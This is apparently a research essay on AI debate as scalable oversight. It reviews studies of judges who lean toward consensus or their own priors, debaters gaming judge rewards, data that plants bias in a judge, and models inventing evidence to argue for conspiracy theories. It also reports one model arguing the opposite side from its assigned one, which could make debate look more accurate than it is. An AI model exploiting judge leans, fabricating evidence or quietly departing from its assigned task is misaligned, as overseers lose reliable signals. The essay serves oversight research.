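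So deference is the better policy for settled questions. But people can look up what experts think without running a debate, so on these questions a debate can only help by catching some of the 50 mistakes. Those mistakes are a small share of the questions, but AI debate is meant for supervising systems that know more than the people checking them. If such a system found that an accepted view was false, as the view that stress causes most stomach ulcers turned out to be, a judge who followed the consensus would mark the discovery as an error.

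Other questions are too new to have an expert consensus to defer to. If the training text has no majority view either, and the judge has no lean, the verdict depends on t alone. The three protocols in the table would then be right 70%, 61% and 50% of the time, although they all scored 70% in testing. If the text does have a majority view, perhaps because popular writers took a side before the specialists did, s would favour that view whether or not it was true.

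It is also hard to know how often the consensus is wrong on the questions that matter. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, considers human judges who are wrong on a small, unknown share of questions. It warns that this share depends on which questions are counted. People might make few mistakes on ordinary questions but many on the strange ones that trained debaters steer them towards. Similarly, experts could be wrong on 5% of the questions they agree on, but on a much larger share of the ones people think are worth debating. A commenter asked how anyone could check the share without knowing the true answers. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes provide better answers to compare with.

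### What happens if verdicts become training rewards?

During a test, a lean towards the consensus causes errors on a few questions. If developers use the verdicts as rewards, the model can learn to exploit the lean.

Suppose the consensus on some question is wrong and the debaters choose their own answers, as Irving and colleagues proposed. If t is larger than s + c, the true answer wins more often, so a debater that learns to win will defend it. If t is smaller, the debater will learn to defend the consensus, even if it could tell that the consensus is wrong. When t is 0.45 and s + c is 0.4, the true answer wins only 51% of the time, and a model may learn very little from such a small difference.

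Training with assigned sides could work better. Many training methods, including the one in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the best ones. If every attempt to defend the dissenting side has the same handicap, the handicap doesn't affect the comparison, and the model can still learn which dissenting arguments work best. This might even shrink the strength gap. But if the judge sides with the consensus every time, all the dissenting attempts fail equally and the model can't learn anything by comparing them.

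The closest experiments are in test-time reinforcement learning, where a model answers the same question many times and earns a reward whenever it gives its own most common answer. That answer need not match the majority view in its training text, but the reward has the same flaw, because it counts a popular wrong answer as correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the model's answers with each round of training. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a reward of this kind, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1 whether or not that answer is right.

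In one experiment in *Hi-TTRL* (2026), the reward from majority voting rose nearly to its maximum, while the reward the model would have earned for correct answers fell almost to zero. A model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) ended up answering "0" to unrelated science problems. It sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning but still answered 0, because only agreement was rewarded.

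Despite these failures, majority-vote training usually works. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, found that it raised accuracy by 20.4 points on average across 42 pairings of models and tests. As with deference, rewarding the majority answer works well when the majority is usually right, but the vote discards the right answer when it is in the minority.

The usual statistics may not reveal that harm. In a training run that *TRUER* (2026) examined, rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of all reward errors by the end. The rewards still looked accurate overall because most other wrong answers correctly received no reward. Elasky and colleagues consider rewarding a wrong answer more harmful than failing to reward a good one, because it reinforces the model's flawed reasoning, while a missed reward only fails to reinforce a good answer.

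Training against a judge without an opponent can go wrong in a similar way. In one of Wang's experiments, the share of a small model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. An opponent seems to help. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it, and stayed near its peak longer with debate.

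But the critic in those experiments could point to a faulty step, and it still struggled to convince the judge. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it improved only slowly, although the same model readily learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A dissenting debater with little evidence, facing a judge who leans toward the consensus, would probably struggle more.

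Developers can also increase s + c without training on verdicts. If they choose prompts, judges and protocols by their scores on consensus-labelled questions, an increase in s or c looks as good as an increase in t. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do research, optimisation leaves mostly the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A false belief shared by the debaters, the judge and the reviewers would be such a mistake.

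### Where the model is too simple

The model uses one value of s for every question, but s probably varies. If t stays at 0.45 and s + c is 0 on half the questions and 0.8 on the other half, the test score is still about 69%, and average accuracy where the consensus is wrong is still 51%. But that average now combines 61% on one half with 41% on the other, so debate would be useful on some mistaken beliefs and misleading on others.

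The model also uses the same t and s whether the consensus is right or wrong. But t may be smaller on questions where experts are wrong, because they would probably have accepted the truth if it had been easy to demonstrate. If t fell from 0.45 to 0.2 while s + c stayed at 0.4, accuracy would drop from 51% to 45%. On the other hand, a consensus that is about to collapse may already have serious critics in print, which would make s smaller and help the dissenting side.

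Truth and strength are also not fully separate. Research tends to turn up more evidence for true claims, so a model may have better material for the consensus side partly because the consensus is true. If experimenters took that material away to make the debaters equal, they would also remove some of the truth advantage. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive models gained more from defending the correct answer, so t may grow with the debaters' skill.

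## Do debaters win more often when they defend what they already believe?

A model's prior beliefs are easier to measure than the balance of views in its training text. In 2025, a team at the University of Buenos Aires tested whether these beliefs affect who wins debates, using 145 moral and opinion questions to which four models gave stable answers. *Are AI debaters more persuasive when they believe what they're arguing?* (Spinelli and Carro) summarises the experiment, in which the models were more persuasive when they defended their own answers.

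If debaters win more often when they defend what they already believe, they seem to argue better for those views. If so, and if training text shapes what models believe, the majority view in that text would usually get the better debater. But if an AI judge shares the debaters' beliefs, the side that matches those beliefs could win more often even when both sides argue equally well.

### The experiment

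The debaters were o3 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model. Most of the questions describe a situation and ask what the model would do. For example, a student could search the internet during an online exam, or a personal trainer could claim certifications they don't have. Other questions ask for opinions or predictions. None has an official correct answer, so the team could not measure the judge's accuracy.

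The models' answers hardly varied. The team asked each question six times and calculated the entropy of the responses, a measure of how mixed they were:

H = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of the six responses in each category (the first answer, the second answer, or a refusal to choose), and Σ adds up the categories. H is 0 when all six responses agree, 0.45 when one differs, and at most 1.10. The four models averaged between 0.011 and 0.021. GPT-4o averaged 0.0124, which is what a model would get if one of its six responses differed on four of the 145 questions and all six agreed on the rest.

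A stable answer isn't necessarily a belief, though. A model that had only learned to recite the respectable answer would be just as stable.

The team also let the models choose which side to defend. When the models knew nothing about the judge, they rarely argued against their priors. When they were given a description of a judge whose views conflicted with those priors, they often switched sides. This complicates the original 2018 proposal, in which debaters choose their own answers, because a model may choose the answer it expects to win with instead of the one it believes.

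The team compared the models' persuasiveness by having every pair debate every question twice, switching sides for the second debate. Four models make six pairs, so each question had 12 debates of three rounds each. The team instructed the debaters never to concede or abandon their side.

The team ran consultancies as well as debates in two formats. In the simultaneous format, the debaters wrote at the same time and Haiku judged each transcript in two orders, which gave 24 verdicts per question. In the sequential format, the debaters took turns. The simultaneous debates are better evidence because Haiku favoured whoever spoke second in every sequential pairing except o3 against Gemini.

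### Every model did better on its own side

With sides balanced, o3 was clearly the best debater. Its Elo rating in the simultaneous debates was 111, against 13 for Claude Sonnet 4, −35 for GPT-4o and −88 for Gemini. It beat Gemini 80% of the time.

The team then rated each model as two competitors, one defending its prior (aligned) and one arguing against it (misaligned). All four models rated higher when aligned. Consultants also won more often when aligned, so the pattern doesn't depend on having an opponent.

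In the sequential debates, stronger models did not consistently have smaller gaps between how well they argued for and against their own beliefs. Only o3, the strongest model, and Gemini, one of the two weakest, had fairly small gaps. GPT-4o did much worse when arguing against its beliefs, which lowered its overall rating. Claude Sonnet 4 was almost level with o3 when both defended their beliefs, but fell behind overall because it was much weaker when arguing against its own.

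However, the gaps varied with the debate format. In the simultaneous debates, o3 did substantially better when it argued for the side it already believed, and Gemini's rating fell sharply when it argued against its prior belief.

The team concluded that these results support the central claim behind debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because the misaligned debaters were losing while defending answers they didn't seem to believe. But the results support that claim only if the misaligned debaters lost because they argued worse.

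### What swapping sides leaves in

Flip-balancing makes the comparison between two models fair, but it doesn't show why one answer beats another.

Suppose debaters X and Y have the same prior, which favours answer P. Four things can affect the verdict:

- d is how much more skilled X is than Y.
- b is how much better a debater argues when it believes its answer.
- m is how much easier P is to defend on its merits, whoever defends it.
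- c is the judge's lean towards P.

The log-odds that X wins are then:

- d + (b + m + c) when X defends P
- d − (b + m + c) when X defends the other answer

The average of the two is d, so swapping sides correctly measures which debater is more skilled. Half the difference between the two is b + m + c, which produces the gap between aligned and misaligned ratings.

For example, suppose neither answer is easier to defend on its merits, so m is 0. If b were 1 and the judge had no lean, the aligned version of each model would rate about 174 Elo points above its misaligned version. The gap would be the same if b were 0 and the judge's lean were 1.

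The problem is less severe if the debaters disagree. Suppose models A and B believe P, model C believes the other answer, and all three are equally skilled. When A defends P against B, only A argues for what it believes, so the log-odds that P wins are b + m + c. When A defends P against C, both argue for what they believe, so the benefit of belief cancels out and the log-odds are m + c. If P won 73% of the debates against B and 69% of those against C, the log-odds would be about 1 and 0.8, so b would be about 0.2. The judge's lean is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

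It therefore matters how often the four models agreed, and they seem to have usually done so. The team sorted the questions by the moral rule behind the models' answers, such as not cheating or not breaking a promise, and gave each question one rule for all the models. That would have been difficult if the models had often given opposite answers. The team's formula for the aligned and misaligned ratings is also for debates between an aligned debater and a misaligned one, whereas two models that disagreed would both be aligned in one debate and both misaligned in the next. These are only hints, since neither measures how often the models agreed.

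The selection of questions probably made agreement more common. A question stayed in the experiment only if all four models answered it consistently after rewording. Difficult dilemmas, on which models might easily differ, are most likely to fail that test, which leaves a larger share of questions with an obvious respectable answer. For example, most models would say that a personal trainer shouldn't invent certifications, and the judge would probably agree.

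### How much the judge contributed

The team reported that Haiku usually chose the same answer to a question, whichever model defended it. In the simultaneous debates, the more successful answer to each question won 84.5% of the 24 verdicts on average. Random choices would have produced about 58%, since one answer usually gets ahead by luck. Every model defended both answers equally often, so differences in skill can't explain why one answer kept winning.

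For comparison, the most lopsided pairing of models was o3 against Gemini, where o3 won 80% of the time. The answer a debater had to defend affected its chance of winning at least as much as the model debating.

The consultancies give stronger evidence about the judge. Haiku heard from only one side each time, yet the more successful answer still won 77.7% of the verdicts. Each of the four models argued once for each answer, so the more successful answer won an average of about 6.2 of the eight verdicts per question. At most four of those wins could have come from consultants defending it. In the other 2.2 or more, Haiku rejected a consultant arguing for the opposite answer. Consultants with the less successful answer therefore failed at least 55% of the time, even though nobody argued against them.

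The team suggested that the judge's own priors played a substantial part in this but left measuring them to future work, so we don't know how often Haiku's prior matched the winning answer. Some answers may also have won on their merits. The case against cheating in an exam may be better than the case for it, so even a judge with no opinion might keep choosing that side.

*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, one of which was Claude 3.5 Haiku, on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas on which no answer had more than 70% support. Two copies of a model debated for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers then tried different combinations of debaters and judges to isolate the judge's contribution. How often a judge declared a tie depended on the judge and hardly at all on the debaters.

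Radharapu and colleagues concluded that a judge's stance is probably inherent, however persuasive the debaters are. Their measure, the share of ties, supports only part of that conclusion. It shows how willing a judge is to take a side, but the explanation for the aligned debaters' success depends on which side the judge takes. A judge could call ties at a constant rate and still respond to good arguments in the remaining debates.

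Radharapu and colleagues also compared two ways of judging short written cases for each side, without a debate. Some judges scored each case separately, and others compared the two cases directly. Judges favored one side much more often when they compared the cases. When they scored the cases separately, they often gave equal marks if both were well written, and Haiku did so more than the other models. The researchers took this as a sign that a model can write equally persuasive cases for opposite views. Rounding to a scale from 0 to 10 could have hidden small differences, but a large gap in strength should have shown up in the separate scores.

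Debate may not correct a judge's existing bias, either. Carro and colleagues planted beliefs in panels of three AI judges. Watching a debate raised accuracy from 91.2% to 97.1% among judges given true beliefs and lowered it from 10.9% to 3.9% among those given false ones.

### Better arguments that still lost

The Buenos Aires team also compared the arguments directly and found the opposite of what the debates suggested. For each question and each model, it randomly drew three arguments for the model's prior and three against it, one from each round. It then asked GPT-5-chat, another OpenAI model, to compare them in pairs, without telling it which model had written them or what that model's prior was.

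For all four debaters, GPT-5-chat rated misaligned arguments, those that went against the debater's priors, higher on clarity, relevance and support from evidence. When the models argued against their priors, they tended to cite more evidence and give more examples, and they also attacked their opponents more. The difference in attacks was small in the sequential debates, where GPT-5-chat judged the misaligned argument less aggressive 46% of the time.

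This result is hard to reconcile with most explanations of a strength gap. If the models had lacked material for the side they rejected, their arguments for it should have had less evidence. If post-training had made them reluctant to argue that side, they should have hedged, which rarely makes an argument clearer. The ban on conceding may have suppressed some of that reluctance, but it can't explain why the misaligned arguments did better.

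The team's own suggestion comes from research on people. Lying takes mental effort, and liars often tell longer, more elaborate stories, which others may take for better arguments. The team doubted that this applies to language models, which work very differently.

A simpler possibility is that the less respectable answer needs more support. Hardly anyone asks for evidence that a judge should refuse a bribe. A debater defending taking the bribe must find unusual circumstances, give examples and attack the obvious objection. Its argument could contain more evidence and still be less convincing.

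An argument can also be clear and well supported on its own but look weaker once the opponent answers it. GPT-5-chat received single arguments, while Haiku received whole exchanges. If the replies often exposed weaknesses that a reader of one argument would miss, the debates were working as intended.

Finally, the judge's lean could have outweighed the quality of the arguments. Suppose debaters argued slightly better against their priors, so that b was −0.3, while m + c was 1.3. The sum would still be 1, and the aligned version of the model would still rate 174 points higher. Models would then be rated more persuasive when they defend their beliefs, even though their arguments were worse.

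None of these explanations is certain, partly because GPT-5-chat has its own preferences and could have rated long, detailed arguments more highly than Haiku did. But if GPT-5-chat shared the debaters' priors and those priors affected its ratings, it should have favoured the aligned arguments. It didn't, which makes it less likely that the aligned arguments were better in general.

### Judges reward claims they already believe

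If the judge's beliefs matter this much, their effect should appear even when neither side argues better. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, tested this with 27,756 arguments on 1,263 claims, matching the arguments for opposite positions. Some claims were misinformation, some were harmful, such as stereotypes, and others were matters of opinion. Fifteen models then rated how persuasive the arguments were on a scale from 1 to 7.

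Some of the arguments were single sentences with no support. One model gave the sentence "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a score of 1. When the researchers changed "can" to "cannot", the score rose to 6, and the model praised the sentence for relying on evidence, although it contained none. Human raters gave both sentences a 1.

All 15 models favoured claims that fitted their training, by up to 3.4 points. Zahraei and colleagues tried four versions of the instructions, including one that told the model to judge the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. None of the four versions removed the effect for misinformation and harmful claims. Telling the models to set their own views aside made the effect worse in 35% to 43% of conditions.

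The models' explanations suggest that they usually noticed when evidence was missing. The researchers examined cases in which a model scored an unsupported sentence 5 or higher. In 88% of them, the model acknowledged that the sentence had no evidence but rated it highly anyway, often because it was generally accepted. In another 11%, the model referred vaguely to studies or a scientific consensus that the sentence didn't mention, and in the remaining 1%, it named specific sources that weren't there.

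They also tested seven models as debate judges, using two speeches with the same structure, one for a true claim and one for a false one. The order of the speeches did not explain the results. When the false claim was a harmful one, these were some of the advantages that judges gave to the true side:

| Judge | Extra points for the true side |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 |
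| Aya Expanse 8B | 1.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.36 |

The speeches here were built alike, so neither debater was more skilled, which shows that a judge can give an advantage to the side it believes even without a difference in skill. The size of that advantage varies a great deal between judges, so results from one judge may not hold for another. It can also change with the instructions. When the researchers asked OLMo 3 to explain its reasoning, the advantage it gave rose from 0.36 points to 2.86.

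In a related test, models were asked to check a claim against an authoritative document that supported it. When the claim was misinformation, Gemma 2 9B went against the document in 90% of cases, GPT-4o mini in 39% and OLMo 3 in 19%. With a judge like Gemma, giving the dissenting debater better evidence might not change the verdict, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the debater had never lacked evidence.

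These judges disobeyed an instruction to rate rhetoric alone, but disobeying in favour of the truth does little harm. Bleach doesn't cure COVID-19, and a supervisor who knows that should use the knowledge. However, the model's beliefs, expert opinion and the truth all agree on these claims, so the ratings can't show which of them the judge was following.

To separate them, Zahraei and colleagues invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik. There are no facts about Anvik, so no rating can be more accurate than another. They trained one copy of OLMo 3 on 1,002 documents that praised Anvik and another on 836 that criticised Anvik, then asked both to rate arguments about Anvik's character.

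The ratings shifted toward the view expressed in the documents. After the praise, the score for the bare claim that Anvik is smart rose from 1 to 6, and some strong arguments against Anvik fell from 7 to 1. After the criticism, the score for the claim that Anvik is a criminal rose from 1 to 7. The average changes were much smaller. Praise raised the scores of simple positive claims by about 1.2 points and lowered those of strong negative arguments by about 1.1. Criticism raised the scores of simple negative claims by 1.3 points and lowered those of simple positive ones by 1.7.

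The averages are a better guide than the swings of five or six points, because the original ratings were erratic. Before this training, OLMo rated the claim that Anvik is smart a 1 and the claim that Anvik is compassionate a 7, although it had no information about either. The training was also extreme. OLMo went through the praising documents 40 times and the critical ones 500 times, and every document in a set took the same side, which rarely happens in real training text.

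Even so, this is the clearest evidence that one-sided text can make a judge favour one side regardless of the truth. In the verdict model, the text changed c. The effect ran in both directions, so the training had not simply made the judge more generous or more severe.

### The part played by preference training

Zahraei and colleagues also looked at when the judges' bias arises, using Tulu 3, an open model with published versions from three stages of post-training. In the first stage, the model imitates good answers. In the second, direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. In the third, it receives rewards on tasks with checkable results.

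For misinformation, the gap between the accepted claim and its opposite was 2.44 points after the first stage, 3.29 after the second and 3.14 after the third. For harmful claims, it was 1.97, then 2.44, then 2.38. Preference training, the second stage, widened the gap, and the third stage barely changed it.

But about three quarters of the final gap was already there after the first stage. The comparison doesn't include the model before post-training, so it can't show how much of the bias came from pretraining. Zahraei and colleagues blame the data more than the training method. In two collections of safety examples, they found many claims, which a model should refuse, that certain social groups are superior, but no such claims about other groups. Models' ratings of claims about those groups were lopsided in the same way. This is a correlation, unlike the experiment with the invented doctor.

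If preference training strengthens the judge's lean, it could also strengthen the debaters', since developers train both in similar ways. But it could affect debaters quite differently, because writing a persuasive case for a false claim takes a different skill from finding the claim unpersuasive. The misaligned arguments that GPT-5-chat preferred all came from models that had been through post-training.

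The kind of question may matter too. In the experiments on accepted facts, judges gave high scores to single sentences they agreed with. When Radharapu and colleagues gave GPT-4o one-word answers to questions that divide people, it scored both sides very low and rarely preferred either. The two results aren't strictly comparable because the formats differed, but they fit the idea that a judge's bias toward the side it agrees with is strongest where its training text is most one-sided. If so, tests on contested moral questions would underestimate the bias on questions with an expert consensus.

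### From moral priors to factual majorities

In the original sequential debates, GPT-4o had a much larger gap between aligned and misaligned ratings than o3, which is hard to attribute to the judge. All four models faced the same judge and questions, so if m and c had caused the whole gap, and the models had the same priors, every model should have had about the same gap. The difference suggests that belief affected how some debaters argued, or at least affected some more than others.

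That evidence is weak. With 145 questions, the models would vary somewhat by chance, and Gemini's gap looked small in one format and large in the other. The gaps would also differ if the models' priors occasionally disagreed. Variation alone can't show that the average debater argues better for its beliefs, because the same pattern could arise if belief helped GPT-4o a little and made no difference to o3, or if it made no difference to GPT-4o and hurt o3.

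The results on moral questions also may not apply to factual ones. A model can argue that a promise matters, or that breaking it would do more good, without citing studies, but disputing a medical consensus requires trials, mechanisms and explanations for the opposing evidence. If the training text contains few of these, the dissenting debater could be at a much greater disadvantage than one defending an unpopular moral choice. In that case, the strength gap would be larger on factual questions than in the experiment on moral ones.

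Debates on moral questions could also overstate how much a debater's beliefs affect its chance of winning, because post-training may make models reluctant to defend the less respectable answer. That reluctance wouldn't arise in an obscure factual dispute.

Neither experiment had debaters argue for and against the majority view on a factual question while holding the judge's leaning constant. The debates tested how models argue, but used moral and opinion priors and did not trace where those priors came from. Zahraei and colleagues tested factual claims and deliberately changed the training text, but used the retrained models only to rate arguments, not to write them.

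Using human judges can partly address this problem. An AI judge has usually learned from much of the same text as the debaters, so its beliefs are likely to match theirs. People's beliefs vary more, and researchers can ask about them before the debate. If a model's arguments for an accepted account persuade people more than its arguments against it, even people who started out undecided, the difference is less likely to come from beliefs that the debater and judge share.

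## Are models less persuasive to people when they argue against the accepted account?

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models persuade undecided people, in four experiments with 3,996 American adults. When models were free to invent evidence, most were about as persuasive for conspiracy theories as against them. The accepted account gained a clear advantage when a model had to use only information it judged accurate.

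### Conspiracy theories and undecided listeners

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the moon landing was faked, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept only people whose rating was between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each of them to chat with a model that argued either for the theory or against it. People sent four or five messages on average, then rated the theory again.

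These chats were much like consultancies with a human judge. Random assignment meant that similar people with similar theories heard each side. Participants also started near the middle of the scale, at about 55 in the first experiment, so a lean towards the accepted account is less likely to explain the results than it was with AI judges.

The researchers used an AI model with web search to fact-check the theories, and it rated 91% of them false and 2% true. Arguing against the accepted account therefore nearly always meant arguing for something false.

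The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. Whichever side it argued, it was instructed to make the most compelling case it could and was allowed to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The second experiment used the standard GPT-4o with the same instructions, and belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The safeguards had little effect, as the model tried to argue for the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them.

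Chance could explain both differences between the two sides. The margins of error also allow for an advantage for the accepted account of up to about 1 point in the first experiment and 3.6 points in the second. Something else could also have cancelled out an advantage from arguing for the truth. For example, people who heard the case for the theory reported learning more new information, which may have made that case more persuasive.

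In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against the theory moved at least 40 points towards the model's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguments for the theory more often produced small shifts. This difference matters for debate because a judge has to pick an answer, and an average shift in belief doesn't show how many people would have picked each one.

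### What happened when the model had to be accurate

In the third experiment, the standard GPT-4o had to argue using only accurate and truthful claims. This hardly changed how well it argued against the theories, but it made the model much less persuasive when it argued for them.

| Version of GPT-4o | Shift when arguing for the theory | Shift when arguing against it | False claims for the theory | False claims against it |
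|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

Part of the drop occurred because the model argued for the theory as instructed in only 85% of conversations. In many of the others, it began presenting accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in these conversations.

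But the model was also less persuasive when it did comply. Its effect in those conversations was about 7.6 points, or 64% of the standard model's. Of the 7.3 points lost between the second and third experiments, roughly 4.3 came from weaker persuasion and roughly 3 came from conversations in which the model refused or changed sides.

That comparison is between separate groups of people, and the researchers had not registered the third experiment in advance. The 6.4-point gap between the two sides within the third experiment is better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to hear one side or the other. The model may have refused mainly when a theory was especially hard to defend, so Costello and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using only theories that the model was willing to support. This reduced the gap to 3.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 6.1. So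 about half of the accepted account's advantage seems to come from refusals and half from stronger persuasion, though the persuasion half is uncertain.

The researchers also judged compliance from the model's first substantive reply. If the model started on its assigned side and later drifted, the conversation still counted as compliant, and the drift would show up as weaker persuasion.

The standard model's case for a theory relied on false claims about five times as often as its case against one, which may explain why the instruction affected the two sides so differently. If the case for a theory weakened because there was too little true material to support it, made-up evidence could hide a debater's disadvantage.

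However, removing false claims may not be the whole explanation. In the most accurate quarter of conversations in which the standard model argued for the theories, belief rose by 11.5 points, compared with only 5.1 in the most accurate quarter under the new instruction. If false claims alone had made the standard model more persuasive, its accurate conversations should have been weak too. The instruction may also have made the model hedge or volunteer evidence against its own side.

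In all three experiments, most of GPT-4o's claims for the theories were accurate, so the 11.5-point rise also shows how misleading accurate claims can be. A model can pick out suspicious details, leave out the context and let the listener draw the wrong conclusion.

GPT-4o could therefore argue for the dissenting side about as persuasively as for the accepted one, at least on conspiracy theories. The gap in strength appeared when the instructions changed, so it partly reflects how the experimenter sets up the debaters and is not a fixed limit on the model's ability to argue.

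### Newer models and a debater that changes sides

The fourth experiment tested four models that were among the most capable at the time. The instructions again allowed them to invent evidence, so any restraint had to come from the models' own training. Three of the four usually did as they were told:

| Model | Shift when arguing for the theory | Shift when arguing against it | Complied when told to argue for it | False claims for the theory |
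|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 94% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88% | 89% |

Neither side was consistently more persuasive across these models. Claude was more persuasive when it argued for the theories, while Gemini was more persuasive when it argued against them. Part of Gemini's gap probably comes from the 12% of conversations in which it didn't comply. Claude made the fewest false claims of the three models but was the most persuasive, so making more false claims doesn't necessarily make a debater more persuasive.

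GPT-5.2, by contrast, complied in only 21% of conversations when told to argue for a theory. It argued against the theory in about 63% and declined in about 16%. Belief in the theories fell by 14 points on average among these people, who were supposed to hear the case in favour. Only 3.6% of the model's claims were false. Nobody had told it to be accurate, so this restraint presumably came from post-training.

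A debater like this could make AI debate look far more accurate than it is. Suppose a judge picks each side half the time when both debaters defend their sides, and always picks the consensus when the dissenting debater abandons its side. If that debater keeps to its side in 21% of debates, the judge picks the consensus answer about 89% of the time. That would count as 89% accuracy on a test that takes expert consensus as the correct answer, although the judge has learned nothing from the arguments. On questions where the consensus is wrong, the judge would be right only 11% of the time.

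If the dissenting debater keeps to its side in 85% of debates, as GPT-4o did when told to be accurate, the two figures are 57% and 43%. This distortion is much smaller and would be easier to mistake for a modest advantage for the truth.

*MillStone* suggests that models may refuse less often in debates than in these chats. But GPT-5.2 mostly argued for the other side instead of refusing, and a test that counts only refusals wouldn't detect this.

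### How people rated the arguments

Participants also rated the strength of the model's arguments from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, the arguments for the theory averaged 4.11 and those against it 3.84. The second experiment had the same pattern. Participants also found the model less adversarial when it argued for the theory.

These ratings don't necessarily mean that the model argued better for the theories. People had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the model had to challenge their suspicions when it argued against a theory but could build on them when it argued for one.

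The pooled result is the opposite. It combines ratings of how strong, informative, collaborative and impartial the model was, using conversations from all four experiments in which it complied. The combined score was 0.23 standard deviations higher when the model argued against the theories. The first two experiments supplied nearly half of all participants, so if this figure is right, ratings in the other two must have strongly favoured the model arguing against the theories. But Costello and colleagues state in their discussion that people viewed the model arguing for the theories more favourably. Until this conflict is resolved, we can't tell from the ratings which side had the better arguments.

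The fourth experiment found a much clearer difference in what people were willing to say publicly. Participants wrote a mock social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a model argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by about 24 percentage points. That share rose by about 9 points after Claude or Grok argued for the theory, and by 4 after Gemini did.

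The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. For the same reason, a debate judge who has to defend a verdict to colleagues might lean towards the accepted account even if both debaters were equally persuasive.

### Arguing for political candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested similar conversations with voters before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. There is no expert consensus on which candidate is better, but these experiments may still show what happens when a model argues against its own leanings. If the models leaned left, like the three that Ceron and colleagues studied, they did this when they argued for the right-leaning candidate.

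The researchers instructed the models to be fact-based, but the models made more inaccurate claims for the right-leaning candidate in all three countries. On a scale from 0 to 100, the accuracy gap was 22.5 points in the United States, about 6 in Poland and about 2 in Canada. The researchers also had 12 other models write opening replies for the American experiment, and claims for Donald Trump were less accurate than claims for Kamala Harris across all of them.

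This gap does not appear on every two-sided question. In a related experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the model's claims were about equally accurate whichever side it took.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, interpret the gap between the candidates as a sign of imbalances in the models' knowledge. That would fit the idea that training text supplies better material for one side. But a model could also be repeating inaccurate claims that a candidate's supporters often make, in which case it would have plenty of material for that candidate, but much of it would be wrong.

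An AI model rated the accuracy of these claims, so its ratings could be biased. Its ratings of news articles agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and on average a group of Democrats and Republicans agreed with each of the 80 evaluations they checked. But it seems to have penalised one-sided wording as well as factual errors. For example, it gave one passage praising Harris a score of 0, mainly because the passage was subjective and biased.

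Despite the differences in accuracy, the two sides were almost equally persuasive in Canada and Poland. In Canada, models arguing for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, moved people 4.6 points towards him, and models arguing for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, moved them 5.2 points towards him. In Poland, the shift was 5.2 points for both Rafał Trzaskowski and his right-leaning opponent, Karol Nawrocki.

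The American results were less even. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), conversations about policy moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris and likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Each figure comes from a different group of listeners, so the gap is hard to interpret. The models may have argued better for Harris, or Trump voters may have been more open to persuasion or heard less about Harris beforehand. The conspiracy experiments avoid this problem because the same kind of people heard both sides.

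Inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. The paper's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), includes draft text in which the researchers report no association between accuracy and persuasiveness. They add that the model arguing for Trump was less accurate than the one arguing for Harris but no more persuasive, and if anything slightly less. But they did not control how accurate each conversation was, so a strictly honest model might have argued even less persuasively for Trump.

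### Why factual material matters

The election experiments also tested models that had to argue without facts. In Canada, this cut the effect for both candidates by about half. In Poland, the shift towards Trzaskowski fell from 5.2 points to 1.9, and the shift towards Nawrocki fell from 5.2 to 0.4.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) found something similar among people who already believed a conspiracy theory. A model arguing against their theory normally reduced belief by 10.9 points, but by only 3.8 points when it had to argue without evidence or reasoning. Halving the length of its replies made no detectable difference.

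If models persuade mainly by supplying information, a model that has to be accurate should be less persuasive when it argues for a side with little true information available. A model that doesn't have to be accurate can make false claims instead. David Rand, who worked on both the conspiracy and election studies, says in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to supply an enormous number of facts will eventually run out of good ones and start using worse ones. It would presumably run out sooner on the side with less evidence.

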